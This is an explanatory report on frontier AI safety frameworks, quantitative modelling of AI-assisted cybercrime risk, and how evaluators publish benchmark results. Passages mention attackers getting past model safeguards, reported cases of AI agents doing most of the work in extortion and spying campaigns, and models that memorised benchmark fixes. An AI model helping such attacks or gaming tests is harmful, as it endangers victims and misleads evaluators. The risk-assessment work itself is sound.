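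The levels also change over time within one company. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 had Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version dropped Low and Medium because they had no practical effect on the company's decisions. It also removed persuasion as a category and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. A model assessed under the new version may therefore lack a High rating in persuasion without being less persuasive than an older one.

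*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the framework's lower risk levels were useful even if they triggered nothing, because they gave people a scale for comparing models. This is a fair point about reporting, since a move from Low to Medium would have been an early sign of progress, and the new version of the framework does not distinguish between models below High. But more levels would help only if the tests could reliably tell them apart, and test scores could show the same progress in more detail.

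Anthropic has moved further away from ranked levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy matched each capability level with a set of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't implement the safeguards in time. In March 2025, it added a threshold for weapons and split its threshold for AI research into two (Anthropic 2026, list of updates).

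Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, cover a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, while the notes on AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. The policy now relies more on a written argument about risk and less on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

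Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, uses the term "critical capability levels" and relies on tests that warn before a model reaches one. The idea resembles OpenAI's warning scores. Such a test should give a positive result while the model is still safe, so that result is a reason to look closer, not a finding of danger.

OpenAI's approach has continued to change since Astra. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When Astra reached it, the September finding still used the 2025 definitions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI promised a revision that would cover safeguards in training as well as at release.

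By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A positive verdict in such a review covers the model and its safeguards together, so it isn't evidence that the model itself lacks dangerous abilities.

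A common measure could make the levels easier to compare. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before exceeding a limit.

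OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from the company's internal code. Even without these problems, two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they can attack a computer network.

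### Vague thresholds and the case for judgement

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Companies often said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause.

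The researchers conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions from its framework or to tell whether it had kept its promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical commentary, similarly argues that the 2025 version commits OpenAI to little because it specifies almost nothing about the tests or how sure the company must be.

The low scores should be treated with some caution. Several of the researchers work for SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they used, and they scored what companies had written down, not what the companies did or how well they did it. The results also predate Anthropic's rewrite. But the Astra case supports the complaint about wording, because the verdict there depended on undefined words such as "many" and "hardened".

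The best argument for relying on judgement is that nobody yet knows how to write a good fixed rule. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would get 75% on governance, such as who makes decisions, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but they have far less good practice to copy on thresholds.

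Fixed score thresholds also go out of date quickly. OpenAI retired the hacking exercises behind its earlier cyber verdicts because models had become too good at them. A rule that tied Critical to ExploitBench would have relied on a 100% score that memorised answers may have inflated. A rule that used biology scores without adjusting for refusals would have made a model look less dangerous because it refused to help during the test. People who read the transcripts can notice these problems, which a formula would miss.

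Relying on judgement also has a weakness, because the people judging work for a company that wants to sell the model. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and that only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. Competition could lead a company to interpret a vague threshold more leniently each time, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

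A developer can combine the two approaches by stating in advance which results lead to which verdict, and publishing its reasons whenever it departs from that rule. OpenAI already does part of this by setting warning scores before it tests a model, but its framework doesn't specify how many tests a model must pass to reach a level. In biology, passing three of four tests led to a High verdict and passing none of four led to a finding that Astra wasn't Critical, but a reader can't tell what passing one of four would have meant.

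## How capability scores are turned into estimates of harm

OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but the tests it uses to judge a model measure how well the model answers questions or attacks software. A more capable model could help someone do more damage, so a high score is evidence of risk. But it doesn't measure risk, because the damage also depends on who can use the model, how often they attack, how well their targets are defended and how much each victim loses. For example, the same model poses much less risk on a server with restricted access than as a free download.

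Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise many cyber thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. Estimating harm requires combining the capability score with facts it doesn't capture, a process researchers call risk modelling.

### A chain from attackers to losses

For crimes that people commit with a model's help, the chain usually has four parts:

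expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attempt often has several stages, and the attacker has to get through all of them. The probability of success is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of passing a stage for attackers who passed the earlier ones.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack ten large companies a year. They get in by phishing 20% of the time, get malware working in 25% of those cases, and reach the data or money they want in 40% of the cases where the malware works. Each success costs the victim $5 million. On average, 2% of the 500 attempts succeed, or 10 a year, so the expected annual loss is $50 million.

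If a model raises the chance of success at the malware stage from 25% to 35% and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises by the same factor of 1.4, from $50 million to $70 million.

| Change besides the malware stage | Expected loss | Multiple of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | 1.4 |
| Attacks are easier, so each group makes 12 attempts | $84 million | 1.68 |
| The extra attackers who pass the malware stage are less skilled, and only 20% of them pass the last stage | $60 million | 1.2 |
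| Companies cut the success of phishing from 20% to 15% | $52.5 million | 1.05 |

The effect of less skilled attackers resembles the problem in the biology trial, where help with separate tasks didn't combine into help with the whole sequence.

How much help at a stage can increase the loss also depends on how often attackers already pass that stage. Help can at most quadruple the loss if they pass 25% of the time, but can raise it by at most 18% if they pass 85% of the time. The number of attackers and the number of attempts have no such upper limit.

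### The SaferAI pilot

In March 2025, the research organisation SaferAI tried to connect a test score to one stage of such a chain. Its paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty.

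In the study's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a company in the S&P 500, installs malware, then steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The study covered only the malware stage. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of success at that stage without AI.

Security experts looked at five Cybench puzzles that the fastest teams had solved in 7 to 330 minutes. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve, assuming the group had full access to the model's abilities. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about a puzzle and make an estimate, five minutes to talk it over in one of two discussion groups, and two and a half minutes to revise.

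SaferAI invited 20 experts. Nine attended and seven finished, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The published estimates include five complete sets and two that cover only the first two puzzles.

The researchers concluded that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve all of Cybench would raise that chance to 40–65%. With everything else unchanged, the expected loss would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline with the existing models and 1.6 to 2.6 times with the hypothetical one.

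The ranges give little idea of how the experts disagreed. This table shows averages of their final estimates.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
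| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest puzzle, the five final estimates were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside the published range of 40–65%. Some experts expected a small effect and others a very large one, but a reader who saw only the range would think they roughly agreed on a moderate effect.

Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that making real malware involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

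The discussions probably made the estimates within each group more similar and widened the gap between the groups. One member of group A raised an estimate for the fourth puzzle from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. The five estimates therefore provide less evidence than five independent ones would. The experts also saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said this raised their estimates.

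Murray and colleagues treat the disagreement as a useful result. They argue that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle it, because the experts disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows. They recommend trials that compare people working with and without a model, and combinations of tests with different weaknesses. This seems right, since a new puzzle wouldn't answer either group's arguments.

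### From one stage to a yearly loss

In December 2025, SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to estimate the whole chain. The researchers first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. They then use crime statistics, past cases and expert review to estimate every part of the chain for a world without AI. To test the review, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three.

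Next, they match each parameter (a number in the chain) to an indicator, normally a test whose tasks resemble that part of the attack. They choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty as capability levels. A model is at a given level if it solves that level's task more than nine times in ten, also solves the easier tasks, and mostly fails at the harder ones.

For each parameter and level, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is in that range. They discuss their answers and then estimate again.

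A computer combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's estimates, and calculates a yearly loss. The results show a range of possible losses and how likely each is. Each calculation uses only one expert because someone who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may expect the same at others. Mixing experts within a calculation would often make high and low estimates cancel out, and the range would be too narrow.

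*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to spying by a leading state. It took the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Its indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a test built from real software flaws that people had reported for rewards.

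The researchers asked human experts about only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The scenario had ten parameters and five levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates twice. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts.

### What the nine scenarios showed

With the best models of October 2025, the estimated loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The estimates generally rose further for a model that could solve every task in both tests. No single part of the chain explained most of the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important part.

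The size of the increases is very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, which both humans and Claude assessed, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think comparisons could help people choose which risks to deal with first.

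Estimates can even get the direction of an effect wrong. The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, state spying and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because Claude expected the AI tools of the time to mislead attackers or slow them down, and partly because it often gave a narrower, more symmetrical range than the one in the baseline.

An invented example shows how a narrower range can lower the estimate. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with the mean

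(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million, the mean is about $4.8 million. Suppose Claude estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $2.5 million, with a narrower range of $1.5 million to $5 million. The mean falls to $2.75 million because the upper limit is much lower, even though the most likely damage rose by a quarter. Narrower ranges may also have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

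The human estimates had faults too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently after overlooking it, and another gave the same answer at every capability level. Some experts whose guesses were far from the average gave wider ranges to allow for the difference, but others didn't.

SaferAI's researchers reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data is scarce, and that publishing numbers lets critics find exactly where they disagree. Numbers have this advantage over thresholds that use words like "severe", but they don't show which expert is right.

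### One test for many skills

Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests phishing, yet the phishing scenario had the largest increase. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable test of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). They had to assume that skill at the two hacking tests partly indicates skill at deceiving people. The phishing estimate therefore relies heavily on Claude's prior assumptions about AI and phishing, and only weakly on the scores.

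Using several tests for each parameter would help, but the experts would need to make an estimate for every combination of results, and two tests with five levels each have 25 combinations. The researchers suggest combining the tests into a single hidden measure of ability instead. This could reintroduce the problems of an overall score.

The method also converts a model's results into one level. OpenAI's Codex, using the o3 model, found the flaws in five BountyBench tasks. In a ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The researchers then looked for the longest run of ranks, starting from 1, that adds up to no more than 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated Codex as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

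Codex had actually completed only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a model that was reliable on easy flaws, whereas Codex was erratic but sometimes succeeded on hard ones. Codex could be more dangerous to a company than the model they judged if attackers can keep trying until it succeeds. SaferAI's researchers call the conversion imperfect and say they may run the tests themselves in future.

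GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 12.5% on Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 55% on the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. Claude solved about 99% of the tasks that had taken the fastest team less than 21 minutes, 50% of those that had taken 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of those that had taken longer.

These scores no longer reflect the best models. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, so the current risk may be closer to SaferAI's estimates for a model that solves every task. The human experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers in those estimates than in the others.

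Once models solve every task, the method can't distinguish a model that barely does so from one that is far more capable. Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing tests that current models can't complete, which also lets them estimate the risk from future models. But when models catch up, someone has to find a harder test and ask the experts again, which can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario.

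### Thresholds based on Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with probabilities for each and arrows showing which affect which. SaferAI's method uses a simple Bayesian network.

A network can account for a common cause, such as an attacker's skill. Suppose 20% of attackers are skilled. They succeed at phishing 50% of the time and at the malware stage 60% of the time, while everyone else succeeds at each stage 10% of the time. The average success rates are 18% for phishing and 20% for malware, and multiplying them gives an estimate that 3.6% of attackers pass both stages. The correct figure is 6.8%, because the same skilled people tend to succeed at both.

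SaferAI's researchers deal with this by asking for the chance that an attacker who passed one stage will pass the next. In the example, the right answer for the malware stage would be 38% instead of 20%, since attackers who have got past phishing are more likely to be skilled. But the researchers' networks leave out some connections, such as the way a higher chance of success could attract more attackers.

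Jackson and colleagues want networks that combine test results with other evidence, such as trials and reports of real attacks, and that analysts can update as new evidence arrives. They use phishing as a case study of how to turn descriptions of a threat into measurable variables. They outline how to set limits but don't yet propose a particular threshold that a regulator could apply.

With such a network, a regulator could limit the harm itself, for example by requiring a developer to show that its model has less than a 10% chance of adding $1 billion to yearly cybercrime losses. Murray and colleagues compare this kind of limit with a US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. People who model AI risk have very little data to help them judge such figures, unlike aviation regulators, who have decades of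 flight records.

### Comparing the estimates with real attacks

SaferAI's estimates are hard to test because there is little data on harm from AI. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in losses, records showing no change would be strong evidence against it. But criminals and victims often keep attacks secret. AI abilities and attack methods are also changing at the same time, which makes it hard to link a change in losses to a particular AI ability.

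The researchers want to publish predictions before trials of AI assistance, then compare them with the results. They think security companies could check some predictions against their own records. For example, in one scenario, the predicted number of ransomware attacks per group rises sharply once models can solve all of BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them.

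Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

Both cases fit poorly with Claude's estimates, in which attempts per attacker were never the main source of added risk and AI made state spying less harmful. But they are weak evidence against those estimates, because they show that such attacks can happen, not how common they are or how many the same attackers would have carried out without AI.

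### Safeguards, defenders and rare disasters

In its estimates, SaferAI assumes that attackers can use all of a model's abilities. If only 30% of the groups in the earlier example could get around the model's safeguards, the average chance of success at the malware stage would be 28% instead of 35%, and the expected loss would be 1.12 times the baseline instead of 1.4 times.

Murray and colleagues reply that they could add the probability of access to the calculation, but left it out because determined attackers can still get past the safeguards of leading models. This assumption is reasonable for skilled groups and for models that anyone can download and modify, but less convincing for amateurs or for a model like Astra, whose developer restricts access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

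The estimates also leave out changes in defence. The researchers argue that attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders do, but even if that is true at first, defenders may catch up later. A modest improvement in defence can matter a lot. In the earlier example, cutting the success rate of phishing from 20% to 15% almost cancelled the effect of the model.

Expected loss can also make very different risks look the same. A thousand attacks a year that cost $100,000 each have an expected cost of $100 million, and so does a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $10 billion. A government would probably worry more about the second. SaferAI asked its experts about average damage, and its researchers recommend modelling rare disasters separately.

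A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know its effect on all cybercrime. Adding up the estimates for the nine scenarios wouldn't show this, because each scenario is narrow and together they leave out many kinds of attack.

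## What must be published for results to be reused at another level

Readers need the number of prompts to convert the example report's 2% into a number of unsafe answers, and they need the reference system's score to convert a grade back into a rate. If an evaluator leaves out such information, readers can't do the calculation, even when the published figure is correct.

### A complete record for the example report

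The table lists what another person would need to recompute the example report's total or any of its parts.

| What to publish | Entry in the example report | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item identifiers, each with its labels and mark | 1,200 rows, such as "prompt 412, nonviolent crime, fraud, unsafe" | The rates under other categories, for example in a list that counts phishing as hacking instead of fraud |
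| Counts per category | 12 unsafe of 25 for fraud, 0 of 25 for theft, and so on for all 48 subcategories | How certain a rate is. Both 12 of 25 and 480 of 1,000 are 48% |
| Weights | Every prompt counts equally | That 2% means 24 unsafe answers. With half the weight on fraud, the same answers give 24.5% |
| Overlaps between categories | None | Whether the category counts add up to the total. If the 12 fraud answers also counted under privacy, the counts would add up to 36 |
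| Excluded runs | None | Whether the theft rate is really 0%. If the evaluator had dropped five of the 25 answers, it could be as high as 20% |
| Model version, prompts and settings | The chatbot's version number, system prompt, temperature and length limit | Whether another report on the same chatbot is comparable |
| Judge, its instructions and its error rates | The judge's version and instructions, with a human check of each category | Whether the 48% is real. If the judge wrongly flags many safe fraud answers, the true rate could be far lower |
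| Rule from score to verdict | "Good" if the rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times a reference rate of 2% | That "Good" covers any rate between 1% and 3% |

How a report treats excluded runs can change its headline result more than anything else in the table. A change in this treatment raised METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

### The case for publishing item results

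Burnell and colleagues made the best-known case for releasing this material, in *Science*, in 2023. Burnell and colleagues set out four guidelines:

- Evaluators should break results down by features that they expect to affect performance, or that earlier work has shown to affect it, and should explain how they combined the scores.
- Test designers should vary those features systematically and label each item with them.
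- Evaluators should release every recorded result for every item.
- They should also release the information about each item that others need for their own analyses.

Two of the article's examples show why category rates aren't always enough. One image classifier seemed very good at recognising ships and horses, but it was relying on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. Its score for horses would have looked fine, so somebody had to look at individual images to find the problem. An AI system for breast cancer screening was better overall than six radiologists, yet missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital deciding whether to replace its radiologists with the system or use it alongside them would want to know about those misses.

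Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They blamed weak incentives, since preparing the data takes work and researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. They suggested that funders could require researchers to release results for each test item, and that each set of results could have an identifier that others can cite.

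### What evaluators publish now

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on problems with evaluation reporting, then tried to fill in a short standard summary for three models using only public documents. The developers of OLMo 2, an openly released model, had reported safety as a single average of 80.6 over six datasets, so Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell how it had done on toxicity or bias. If the six datasets counted equally, the model could have scored zero on one and still reached that average by averaging about 97 on the other five.

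They found no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found a description of a safety review but not its results. Three models are too few to show how common these gaps are.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much broader project with a confusingly similar name, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests.

| Finding | Figure |
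|---|---|
| Results missing at least one setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median test | 10.7%, or about 3 of 28 |
| Pairs of a model and a test with results from only one party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Cases where several organisations reported the same metric and their scores differed by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 |

The first row covers basic settings, which for most tests are the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum answer length. Both the developer and an outside party had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a test. On average, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings, and the developers gave none.

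These figures describe a database compiled largely from leaderboards and software logs. A setting mentioned only in a paper's text may count as missing, so the true gaps could be somewhat smaller. But someone comparing hundreds of results by computer would also struggle to find such a setting.

The 51.9% is harder to interpret. The 5% cut-off does not account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements on small tests could be due to chance. Reuel and colleagues also report a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all model-test pairs with results from more than one party. Presumably many of those parties used different metrics, so their scores could not be compared.

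### From a headline score to its evidence

Evaluation Cards gives every score a path through up to five levels: a family of related tests, a composite that bundles several tests, a single test, a split (a subcategory of the test) and a metric. For example, the path for the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH starts at the MATH family, then goes to a composite from the company Artificial Analysis, the test MATH-500, its advanced maths split and accuracy. A reader can see that the score is for one split of one version of the test. Any warning about missing settings applies to that path rather than to everything called MATH.

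The path ends at the metric, so a reader who wants the items has to go to the database from which Evaluation Cards takes its results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which each summary record can link to a file with the prompt, answer and score for every item. The file is optional because many sources never published that data. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 30% of records include the number of samples behind a score. For the rest, a reader can't calculate an error range without looking elsewhere.

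The same score name can also refer to different calculations. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 or 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, depending on which software presented the questions and marked the answers. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if the calculation divides by tokens, the word fragments a model reads, and 8.79 if it divides by words. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared one laboratory's per-token figure with another's per-word figure would see a difference that doesn't exist.

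Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 tests on three models and compared their results with the official ones, item by item. On one test, the two runs had no items in common because the software had selected different examples from the same source, even though the instructions were identical. On another, the official record for one model consisted of empty answers, all scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. Someone with only the totals might have attributed both differences to chance or to the model.

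### What inspecting the items has changed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, with automated tests that decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail missing from the task, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the task.

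The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct fixes would be concentrated among those. Across the whole set, the audit shows that at least 16.4% of problems (82 of 500) are flawed. The other 362 problems may also have flaws, but perhaps different ones, such as tests that accept a bad fix.

If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the apparent slowdown may have come largely from flaws in the test. The 83.6% ceiling is approximate because a model might solve some of the flawed problems with a lucky guess.

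Some successes were also suspicious. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, which suggests that the models had seen this material in training. A remembered fix raises the overall score as much as one that the model worked out.

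OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, a news summary site, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

The mathematics test FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though mathematicians and other staff still had to check those flags. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the share of problems with errors as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These changes affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest tier (38%).

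Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing company's blog, reports that the corrections raised all scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, most earlier claims that one model was better than another at these problems still hold, but earlier estimates of how many of the problems models could solve were too low.

Publishing items doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. SWE-bench Verified was public and nearly all of FrontierMath was private, yet both had many faulty items. Publishing results for each item makes checking easier because they show where to look. OpenAI, for example, used o3's repeated failures to choose which items to check.

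*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) demonstrates two standard statistics for this on OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 items. An item's difficulty is the average share of the available marks that models earn on it. Its discrimination is the correlation between models' marks on the item and their scores on the rest of the test. One MMLU question had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test usually got it right. Other items had discriminations that were near zero or negative, which can mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

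The same paper found an unexpected pattern in a test of simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 such questions by which models tended to get them right. The groups closely matched the correct answers, which were almost all "wolf" in one group, "sheep" in another, and mostly "mouse" and "cat" in the third. The scores therefore seem to depend on which animals a model tends to name as well as on its skill at deduction.

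### Reasons to withhold detail

Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department that houses it. The institute asks evaluators to publish at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The list doesn't include counts per category or results for individual items, so an evaluator could follow it and still publish only the 2%.

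The guidance also recommends three levels of access. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and developers get the details they need to fix their models.

**Training on published items.** If a developer trains a model on a test's questions, the model's score no longer shows how well it would do on new ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publication can help prevent this, because developers can't filter out test items they don't know about. That is true for developers who want to filter them out, but SWE-bench Verified was public and all three models OpenAI probed had still learned some of it.

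ISED recommends keeping some items private and comparing scores on the public and private items. For example, an evaluator might publish a random half of a test and find that a later model gets 90% of the public half right but 70% of the private half. With 100 questions in each half, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but with 25 in each, it easily could. The check therefore works better for a whole test than for a narrow category, which has fewer questions. ISED also warns that developers can use published items to generate similar ones for training, so only withholding a large share gives much protection.

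Even private test items become less useful if developers can run the test as often as they like, because they can adjust a model until its score improves. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored 26 tests on how well they guard against 57 problems that could mislead users, including this one. AILuminate earned points for restricting repeated runs and for keeping its judge private. McGregor and colleagues accept that researchers need item data to improve models, and aim their advice at tests that inform real decisions.

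Private tests also require readers to trust whoever holds them. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders couldn't have found the errors in the private problems.

**Hazardous content.** The twelve unsafe fraud answers in the example report could be working instructions for fraud, and the answers in a test on nerve agents would be much more dangerous. ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and checked such a dataset, with information about its contents and possibly made-up examples. Made-up examples can show readers what the test is like but don't let them find faults in the real items.

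Auditors could check the real items. They should get all of them or choose which to see, because a few randomly chosen answers from the example report would probably include no unsafe ones.

The evaluator already has the item results once the test has run, so publishing them mostly means converting, checking and storing them. Small teams may still find this a burden. But Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without agent tests and repeated runs.

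Full publication and a bare total aren't the only choices.

| What the evaluator releases | What it makes possible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for each subcategory | Recomputing and reweighting every rate, with error ranges | Regrouping items, or comparing models item by item |
| A mark for each item, under a code number | Comparing models item by item, and finding items that good models fail | Whether those items are faulty |
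| All items and answers, to auditors only | Independent checks of the items, labels and marks | Any way for the public to check the auditors |
| All items and answers, to everyone | Checks by anyone | Protection against training on the test and against misuse |

For most safety tests, the best minimum seems to be the second option for the public and full access for auditors. It would have helped with DiagSafe's nuclear prompts, where the difference between MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be due to chance. Each model's marks on the roughly 50 prompts would allow a paired comparison without publishing any text about nuclear weapons. Counts alone would still be a large improvement on current practice, and there seems to be no good reason to withhold them.

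The more subgroups a report contains, the more of them will look alarming by chance. A developer can also advertise whichever ones look best. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important breakdowns in advance where possible. The evaluator would then publish all of them, whatever the results. Advance plans appear to be rare. Reuel and colleagues' database has no link to one for any of its 635 tests, though some may exist elsewhere.

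An evaluator can publish a finding from an unplanned breakdown, label it as unplanned, and test it again on new items. Banning all unplanned breakdowns would go too far, because nobody would have planned to sort deduction questions by which animal was the answer. If the example report's evaluator hadn't planned to report fraud separately, they could use 100 new fraud prompts to check whether the chatbot still failed about half of them.
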